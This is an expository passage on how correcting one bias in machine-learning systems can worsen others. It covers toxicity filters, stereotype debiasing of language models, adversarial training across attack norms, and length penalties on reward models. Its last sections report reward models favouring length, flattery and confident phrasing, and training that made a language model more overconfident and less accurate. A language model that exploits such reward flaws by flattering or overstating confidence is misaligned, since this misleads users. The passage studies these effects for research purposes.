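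The test set contained 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. Disparity was measured as the sum of the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The correction reduced this total by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. False negative rates also became more even, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. This looks like a real improvement on the tested terms, but about 70% of the disparity in false positives remained.

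A hypothetical example in the same paper shows how an evaluation can miss bias even for a listed term. Suppose a filter gives higher toxicity scores to all comments that contain "short", toxic or not, than to comments that contain "tall", but ranks toxic comments above harmless ones equally well within each set. The AUROC is 0.93 for both sets. But with one threshold for all comments, the filter wrongly removes more of the harmless comments that contain "short" than of those that contain "tall". Dixon and colleagues therefore mix each term's comments with an equal number from the whole collection before computing AUROC, which gives 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for "tall".

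Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed further measures of bias that need no threshold and applied them to real comments, which crowd workers had labelled for references to identity. These measures revealed new and potentially subtle biases in existing public models.

Toxicity filters can also respond to dialect. In some training collections, features of African American English are correlated with the "toxic" label, and filters trained on this data flag harmless greetings in that dialect. Balancing identity terms does not address this directly, because a greeting may not contain any. Wikipedia passages probably don't help much either, since editors write them in formal standard English. The template test would not reveal the problem, because it varies the identity term but not the dialect.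 So a filter could treat every listed word evenly and still remove harmless comments by Black authors more often than those by other authors.

### Stereotypes in language models

The broadest test of whether reducing one social bias worsens another comes from language models. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted gender, race, religion and profession one at a time and measured the results in all four categories after each of the 160 interventions. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, not the decisions of a classifier, so it provides no direct evidence about who gets a loan or whose comment a filter removes.

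Two of the four techniques project a bias direction out of the activations, one at a single late layer and the other at the last five layers. BiasEdit changes some of the model's parameters, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype.

The test set, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence with three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation fits a stereotype, one goes against it and one is about dogs. The *stereotype score* $S$ is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than its opposite, so 50 means no overall preference. The *language score* $L$ is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the irrelevant one. The main measure combines them:

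$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50} .$$

ICAT improved significantly in the targeted category in 33 of the 160 interventions (20.6%). It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements of other categories. A fall in ICAT can also come from a loss of language ability, so the second figure is not the rate at which other biases grew. If an intervention lowers $S$ from 60 to 55 and $L$ from 90 to 75, the model has less of a preference for stereotypes, but its ICAT drops from 72 to 67.5.

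The language score fell on average in seven of the ten models, with larger drops in the smaller ones. One BiasEdit run lowered it by more than 20%. Targeting profession lowered ICAT for profession by 3.2 points on average. Targeting race lowered ICAT by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession.

Chand and colleagues also plot changes in the stereotype score alone. Many interventions that lowered it in the targeted category raised it in others, which is the pattern bias substitution would produce. But the techniques also often failed to lower the targeted score. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of its runs, the instruction in 45%, and the two projection methods in 42.5% and 35%. These figures count any decrease as a success, even one that takes the score below 50 and so may reverse the bias.

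The religion results included some of the largest changes in both directions, but they come from only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the model's representations of different categories. A change along one direction also shifts the activations along any other direction that is not perpendicular to it, as with the cue directions that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama. Correcting one bias can therefore shrink or increase another, so overlap predicts side effects, but not necessarily harmful ones.

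### A repair that helped other categories

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, found mostly beneficial side effects. Their method, HEIMAT, first uses prompts to find out which demographic terms a model associates with jobs, hobbies and other descriptions. It then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic term and fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions for each. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the model's predicted word distributions for one set and $\bar p$ is their average, the loss is

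$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero only if all the predictions agree.

Lan and colleagues tried to reduce gender and racial bias, then tested for bias in nine categories using CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the more stereotyped sentence higher, before and after debiasing. At 50, neither kind of sentence is favored overall, so scores closer to 50 are better. CamemBERT and FrALBERT are French models and were tested on a French version of CrowS-Pairs.

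| Category | BERT | ALBERT | TinyBERT | CamemBERT | FrALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (targeted) | 58.1 → 47.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 | 68.2 → 45.7 | 53.0 → 41.7 | 56.7 → 50.7 |
| Gender (targeted) | 58.0 → 50.0 | 57.3 → 54.3 | 50.8 → 48.1 | 57.0 → 52.3 | 47.7 → 48.0 |
| Socioeconomic status | 59.9 → 54.1 | 60.5 → 63.4 | 68.0 → 41.3 | 59.7 → 54.3 | 58.2 → 57.7 |
| Nationality | 62.9 → 64.2 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 54.7 → 46.5 | 62.5 → 37.9 | 60.5 → 60.9 |
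| Religion | 71.4 → 43.8 | 59.1 → 50.5 | 31.4 → 33.3 | 65.2 → 62.6 | 72.2 → 65.2 |
| Age | 55.2 → 63.2 | 66.5 → 55.2 | 58.6 → 46.0 | 53.3 → 52.2 | 38.9 → 45.6 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 45.2 | 75.0 → 71.4 | 47.6 → 65.5 | 52.8 → 48.4 | 81.3 → 79.1 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5 → 58.7 | 46.0 → 58.7 | 47.6 → 49.2 | 58.3 → 63.9 | 40.3 → 58.3 |
| Disability | 61.7 → 58.3 | 86.7 → 75.0 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 62.1 → 77.3 | 42.4 → 48.5 |

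Of the 35 scores in untargeted categories, 26 moved closer to 50 and 9 moved away. Their average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 points to 9.7. Religion improved in all five models, but nationality improved in only two, and one of those gains is doubtful because CamemBERT went from 62.5 to 37.9, which is almost as far from 50 on the other side. Lan and colleagues take the results as a sign that social biases are related, so that reducing one can partly reduce others. That seems right for religion, but "consistent" is too strong for the table as a whole. Even in the targeted categories, three of the ten scores moved away from 50.

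The two studies' results could differ because HEIMAT fine-tunes a model on prompts that cover many descriptions and two kinds of bias, while the projection methods remove one direction estimated from a few contrasting phrases. Prompts about race may also bring in terms related to religion, though nationality would then probably have improved more than it did.

Another difference is that Lan and colleagues tested the untargeted categories only on BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words, whereas the models in the 2025 study generate text one word at a time. Lan and colleagues did apply HEIMAT to GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which also generate text this way, and brought their gender and race scores closer to 50.

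The choice of measure probably matters as well, because ICAT penalizes lost language ability and CrowS-Pairs does not. Lan and colleagues tested language ability separately with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and BERT's average score barely changed, from 79.2 to 79.1. However, they trained BERT further on those tasks before scoring it, which could have repaired some damage.

Part of the improvement may also come from high starting scores. Most of the original scores were well above 50, so a change that weakened the model's preferences in general would move them closer to 50 even if the biases had no specific link. Three of the seven untargeted scores that began within 5 points of 50 moved away from it, compared with six of the other 28. Applying HEIMAT and the four older techniques to the same models, and reporting stereotype and language scores separately, would show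 how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

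## Training against one kind of attack and exposure to others

Most of the methods described so far weaken a particular cue, such as a background, a word or a demographic attribute. *Adversarial training* instead weakens any cue that a small change to the input can overturn. For each training picture, the procedure searches for the change that makes the classifier do worst, within a stated limit, and then trains the classifier on the altered picture with its original label. The objective is

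$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to picture $x_i$ and $\epsilon$ is the limit. GroupDRO has the same min-max form, but it takes the worst case over groups of examples instead of over changes to each one. Nobody can check every permitted change, so the search takes a limited number of steps and may miss the worst one.

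The double bars denote a *norm*, which measures the size of a change. A digital picture is a list of colour values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 allows faint noise that shifts every value by up to 8 steps. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a limit on it can allow large changes to a few values. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture.

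Adversarial training is a form of bias reduction because the permitted changes to a picture leave its correct label the same. If faint noise can reverse a cue, a classifier that relies on the cue has a high loss on the altered pictures, and training weakens that reliance. The developer doesn't have to name the cue, but the choice of norm and limit for the changes determines which cues count as fragile. A fragile cue can carry real information about the task, so it isn't always a shortcut.

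Training a classifier against one kind of attack may not protect it from other kinds of change to its inputs. The training may also make those changes more harmful than before, and it may lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### One strong cue and many weak ones

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies a simple task in which all three problems can occur. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals the label with probability $p_0$. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt d$.

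With $d = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.9$, for example, each weak feature leans towards the label by only 0.02, but their sum has the right sign 97.7% of the time. A classifier that uses the sum is therefore more accurate than one that uses $x_0$. But noise of 0.04 per feature reverses the lean and cuts the sum's accuracy to 2.3%. The same noise is far too small to reverse $x_0$, so training against this noise favours $x_0$.

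The new classifier is right 90% of the time, with or without the noise. However, an $\ell_1$ change of 2, applied entirely to $x_0$, can make every answer wrong. The same change would hardly affect the old classifier, because 2 is tiny compared with a sum of about 200.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier avoids this conflict. Let $a$ be the probability that a classifier answers $+1$ when $x_0$ looks as it does for the label $+1$ and the weak features look as they do for $-1$. Let $b$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ in the opposite case. The noise reverses the weak features and the $\ell_1$ change reverses $x_0$, so the two accuracies are

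$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 (1-b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 (1-a).$$

They add up to 1, so average accuracy over the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could get by always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar bound for $\ell_\infty$ noise paired with small rotations and shifts. Real pictures contain many more cues than this, so the proofs show that such a conflict can arise, but not how common it is.

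### Protection that does not extend to other changes

Their experiments on real pictures show a milder conflict. They trained networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against attacks that could change each value by at most 4 steps (an $\ell_\infty$ limit) or all values by at most 2,000 steps in total (an $\ell_1$ limit), enough to move seven values across their whole range. The table gives accuracy in percent, with accuracy under attack measured on 1,000 test pictures. The last column counts a picture only if the network withstood both attacks.

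| Training | Unaltered pictures | $\ell_\infty$ changes | $\ell_1$ changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Against $\ell_1$ | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Against the worse of the two | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ noise gave much less protection against $\ell_1$ changes, but it did not make them more harmful, since the ordinary network also got every picture wrong under those changes. Protection from training against $\ell_1$ changes extended better to $\ell_\infty$ noise. Protection hardly extended between noise and rotations and shifts. A network trained on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% under noise, and training on noise raised accuracy under rotations and shifts only from 5.9% to about 9%.

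Some of the apparent protection came from how the networks were tested. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise scored 66.9% under $\ell_1$ changes when the search for harmful changes followed the network's gradient, but 15.0% when the search ignored it. The first layer had learned to ignore changes below a threshold, so the gradient was mostly zero and could not guide the search, a problem called *gradient masking*. Networks trained against three norms at once had the same problem, and the best of them withstood all three on only 52.4% of digits.

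Attackers can also combine changes. A CIFAR10 network trained on the worse of noise and rotation was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to pick one for each picture, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found a similar lack of transfer in classifiers that predict whether a program function contains a security flaw. They tested six detectors with eleven rewrites that neither add nor remove a flaw, such as renaming the function, reordering its parameters or adding a comment. They did not search for the most damaging version of each rewrite, so training on them was data augmentation rather than adversarial training in the strict sense.

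On one dataset of C functions, rewriting only the test code lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The loss was 0.7 points when the training code had the same rewrite and 3.2 points when it had a different one. Training on random mixtures of the other rewrites recovered part of the loss, perhaps because some of the eleven rewrites resemble one another.

The detectors had learned little about the flaws. Risse and Böhme paired each flawed function with its repaired version. Detectors trained on the standard data classified 43.4% of these functions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. The labels are noisy, since a manual check of 100 functions labelled as flawed confirmed only 68. But label noise alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain a score below that.

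### Protection that makes other changes more harmful

The 3.2-point loss is larger than the 2.5-point loss without rewritten training code, and the loss grew for all six detectors. On a second dataset, the average loss in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 4.3 points to 5.9, although the loss shrank slightly for two detectors. Risse and Böhme report the increases as 30.2% and 77.5%, but these are averages of each detector's percentage change, and some detectors started from very small losses.

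The published results also don't include the retrained detectors' scores on the original code. The comparison measures every loss from the original detector's score on that code, so part of the extra loss could be a general decline in accuracy rather than greater sensitivity to the new rewrite.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with normally trained ones of the same design. The twenty covered every combination of two network sizes, two kinds of attack ($\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$) and five attack strengths.

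One of their tests pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken from pictures of either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. This difference was larger than with ordinary training in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the larger network trained against the strongest $\ell_2$ changes, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. On Waterbirds, after retraining of the last layer, the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds grew in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.

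Lower overall accuracy could have explained some of these failures, so Moayeri and colleagues also compared two kinds of unfamiliar picture. Under blur and other corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings, it fell more than this proportion would predict. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so the tests with pasted backgrounds are better evidence about this shortcut.

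Their analysis of linear models explains why the norm matters. For a predictor with weights $\theta$, the worst change within the limit increases the absolute error by $\epsilon \lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$ for an attacker limited by the $\ell_p$ norm. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut nearly always have the same value. A predictor can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, with almost the same predictions. Splitting the weight changes the added error as follows:

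| Attacker's norm | Core feature only | Weight split with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\,\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, using the shortcut makes the predictor harder to disturb, because the attacker must spread a fixed budget over more features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$, so splitting the weight between features does not help. But if the shortcut's values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the shortcut alone gives the same predictions and cuts the added error to $\epsilon/3$, so training against $\ell_\infty$ noise also favours the shortcut.

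An experiment by Moayeri and colleagues also fits this account. They tinted CIFAR10 pictures so that the tint predicted the class, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The stronger the correlation, the better the networks withstood small attacks on test pictures with the same tint. Faint noise can reverse fine detail more easily than a large tint, so a shortcut can be robust to one kind of change and still fail as soon as its correlation with the label breaks. However, this account does not explain why some $\ell_\infty$ networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary ones did.

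### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The networks in that study also lost more accuracy on unaltered pictures when they were trained against larger changes. ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly after ordinary training, 74.1% after training against the weakest $\ell_2$ changes and 56.1% after training against the strongest.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared nearly all of 186 published robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design to estimate the accuracy lost to robust training. The average loss was 3.5 points on CIFAR10 with $\ell_2$ changes, 7.6 on CIFAR10 with $\ell_\infty$ changes, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Exact matches alone gave losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points. These estimates are rougher than those from Moayeri and colleagues'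 matched series because the ordinary networks came from other projects with their own training recipes.

The loss may not have to be this large. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, calculated the accuracy gap between the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one in a simplified statistical setting. Under $\ell_\infty$ noise, the worst-case gap grows with the square of the noise limit, so halving a small limit cuts the gap to about a quarter. In theory, robust classifiers could therefore be almost perfectly accurate, but practical training methods rarely come close.

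### Training against several kinds of change

Recent methods extend the objective to take the maximum over several norms as well as over the changes each one permits. Researchers report *union accuracy*, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every attack in the set. Producing altered pictures for each kind of change adds to the computation needed for training, and *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls this a serious burden when there are many kinds.

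Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid forcing one set of parameters to handle every norm. They train one network against $\ell_1$ changes and another against $\ell_\infty$ changes, then find a curve of intermediate networks between them. Networks at different points on the curve resist different attacks. The method takes a few layers from several of these points as "experts", and a small *router* picks one for each input. Accuracy in percent was:

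| Test set | Unaltered | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 58.3 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 39.7 |

The best earlier method in their comparison had a union accuracy of 15.9% on CIFAR-100 and 37.5% on ImageNet-100. The new method improved both union accuracy and accuracy on unaltered pictures, but on CIFAR-100 it still misclassifies more than four pictures in five under at least one of the three attacks.

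The conflict is sharper between noise and colour changes. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared methods trained on both, using CIFAR-100 images. One method, RAMP, scored 25.5% under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 2.9% under colour changes. Another, MNG, scored 4.7% under noise and 30.3% under colour changes. Because training included both kinds of change, a lack of examples can't explain either method's low score.

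Xie and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The gradient of a network's loss measures how strongly each small change to the picture affects the loss. Suppose the task requires a response $C$ along a direction $u$. The shortest gradient that achieves this has length $C/\lVert u\rVert$. If the network is to ignore colour, its gradient must be perpendicular to every direction of colour change, so only the part of $u$ perpendicular to those directions contributes to the response. If $u$ has length 5 and that part has length 4, the minimum gradient length rises from $C/5$ to $C/4$, which makes small noise 25% more damaging. The argument applies to very small changes and a fixed response, so it explains why ignoring colour can make a network more sensitive to noise but does not predict the size of the losses in the experiments.

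The paper's method guesses which kind of change a picture contains from its pattern of fine and coarse detail, then sends the picture to a matching part of the network. Its accuracy was 13.6% under noise and 37.4% under colour changes. This is a better balance, but training on noise alone achieved about twice the accuracy under noise.

Dividing the work among experts also lets an attacker target the choice of expert. Zhang and Wang tested an $\ell_\infty$ attack that tries to steer each picture to the expert for $\ell_1$ changes and make that expert fail. When they relaxed the rule that every expert must have reasonable protection against all three norms, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 42.0% to 47.5% in the standard $\ell_\infty$ test but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under the steering attack, so a developer who ran only the standard tests would have chosen the more vulnerable version.

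## Reward models: a length penalty that produces overconfidence

Adversarial training deliberately searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Training a language model to score highly on a reward model can involve a similar search, though nobody intends it as an attack.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person (or another model) preferred. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

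$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} .$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The record doesn't include the judges' reasons, so if the preferred answers are usually both longer and more thorough, scoring answers by length fits the data nearly as well as scoring them by thoroughness.

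In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found patterns of this kind in 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Reward models seem to exaggerate such patterns. Bharadwaj and colleagues also built pairs that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

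The language model $\pi$ then trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The second term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving. The best possible model under this objective is

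$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

If one answer outscores another by $d$ points, its odds relative to the other therefore grow by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in the training run described below, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies the odds by about 148. Training for a limited number of steps may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. The factor is the same whether the lead comes from quality or from a flaw in the reward model.

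### Biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for known biases. Four were at or near the top of a standard ranking at the time, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa. For each bias, they also tried the projection method used on word embeddings, which estimates a direction from the difference between two groups' average activations and then removes it.

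The test for length bias used grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. It compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct answer that was either short (171 words on average) or a padded version of the same solution (477 words). The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, length direction removed |
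|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa is biased towards long answers. Removing the length direction reduced its accuracy to chance, so it had been scoring answers to these problems by length and could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The four newer models are biased towards short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

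The padded answers may also be worse in other ways, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them. Removing the direction can't rule this out, because Fein and colleagues estimated the direction from the same kind of rewrite. On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Some of that increase may be justified, as longer answers can be better. But a reward model can therefore favour length on one set of prompts and penalize it on another.

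All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Removing a direction for hedging nearly eliminated this loss, but it also weakened a reasonable preference for plain correct answers over hedged ones on questions the model gets right. Before the removal, the newer models showed this preference in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Afterwards, they did so in 55% to 77%.

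The right amount of correction depends on the model. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it chose the right answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Half the correction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation intact. With one and a half times the correction, the correlation was close to zero in all five models, though DeBERTa's had been near zero from the start.

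Position bias, a preference for answers listed in a certain place, fell less consistently. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

This method did not fix sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the five reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement usually lowered this rate, but it also made correct suggestions less useful. On one dataset, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while the share of its mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction seems to represent agreement whether or not the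 user is right.

Fein and colleagues also place *model style* among the biases that resist removal. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The evidence that this bias resists a linear fix is weaker. After one round of iterative nullspace projection, linear classifiers detected style with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.62, no better than the 0.51 to 0.77 for length.

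### Training with a length penalty

These tests examine the reward model alone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model against a corrected reward and measured what else changed. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five above. The correction subtracts a penalty for length,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{n(y)}{100},$$

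where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. Each run took 600 steps of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
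| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

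Confidence may have risen because the reward model scores hedged answers lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, hedging lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 27.1 points. A length penalty also rewards the language model for dropping hedges, since they make answers longer. At $\lambda = 8$, deleting a ten-token hedge gains 0.8 points from the penalty alone. This reward model may not have needed a length penalty, since it already gave long correct answers lower scores in the maths test.

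Confidence rose by only 0.04, though, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 0.15. Shorter answers could be less accurate for a more direct reason, such as leaving out reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer. Part of the accuracy loss would then come from making answers too short, regardless of confidence. The unchanged MMLU score fits both explanations, because a multiple-choice answer needs little text. Separating them would require a run that shortens answers without changing confidence, or one that changes confidence without changing length.

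The experiment also covers only one small language model, one reward model and one form of penalty, with training prompts from a single dataset. Four runs per setting make chance an unlikely explanation within that setup, but they don't show what would happen with a larger model or a weaker penalty.

A length penalty could also favour flattery, although the training run showed no clear sign of this. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post.

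### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually estimate a correction on a fixed set of prompts and answers, then check it on the same kind of data. One common correction estimates how much the score rises with length on that set, holding other listed features constant, and subtracts that amount. This guarantees that the score has no remaining linear dependence on length in that set, just as LEACE guarantees an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. Neither result is evidence that the method will work on other data. Once training begins, the language model produces different answers, and the correction's effect depends on those.

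Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify a correction by comparing two language models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. In their table, "other features" are irrelevant features that the correction did not target.

| Average true quality | Other features unchanged | Other features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
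| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

With TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality, they count the training run as harmful bias substitution.

They then prove that a fixed test set can fail to distinguish four of these outcomes: successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. In a version of their example, each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality score, each with an average of zero. True reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. On the test set, the three are uncorrelated. The correction subtracts length, so the corrected score is confidence plus quality.

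Now set $\beta = 1$ and train from a reference model whose answers follow a normal distribution, with each number having mean 0 and variance 1. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers and $\rho_q$ the correlation between length and quality, and suppose confidence and quality are uncorrelated. At the optimum, the averages are:

| Reward used in training | Average confidence | Average quality |
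|---|---|---|
| Original | $1 + \rho_c$ | $1 + \rho_q$ |
| Corrected | $1$ | $1$ |

Rewarding length also pulls along whatever is correlated with length, and the correction stops that pull. It therefore changes confidence by $-\rho_c$ and quality by $-\rho_q$. Four reference models give four outcomes:

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
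| 0 | −½ | 0 | +½ | Successful mitigation |
| −½ | −½ | +½ | +½ | Contaminated success |
| −½ | +¼ | +½ | −¼ | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +½ | 0 | −½ | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the reference model. They share the same test set, reward model, correction and true reward, so any benchmark computed from these gives the same result in every row, even if it uses the true quality of each test answer.

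The published proof uses $\rho_c = +½$ in the two middle rows, so confidence falls by ½ after the correction. This still counts as redirection under the paper's definition, which includes any change in another irrelevant feature, even though a fall in a second bias would normally be an improvement. Reversing the sign, as here, makes confidence rise instead, as it did in the training run, and the proof still holds. Anyone who uses the outcome table should report the direction of each change, because otherwise a correction that reduces two biases could count as contaminated.

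The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also requires the test answers to come from a source other than the reference model. If the reference model wrote them and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training would produce. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. There is some practical evidence that benchmark rankings can differ from training results. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, produced the weakest language model.

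Benchmarks that check only how a reward model ranks answers also miss changes in the scale of its scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so they may alter the language model simply by making training stronger or weaker.

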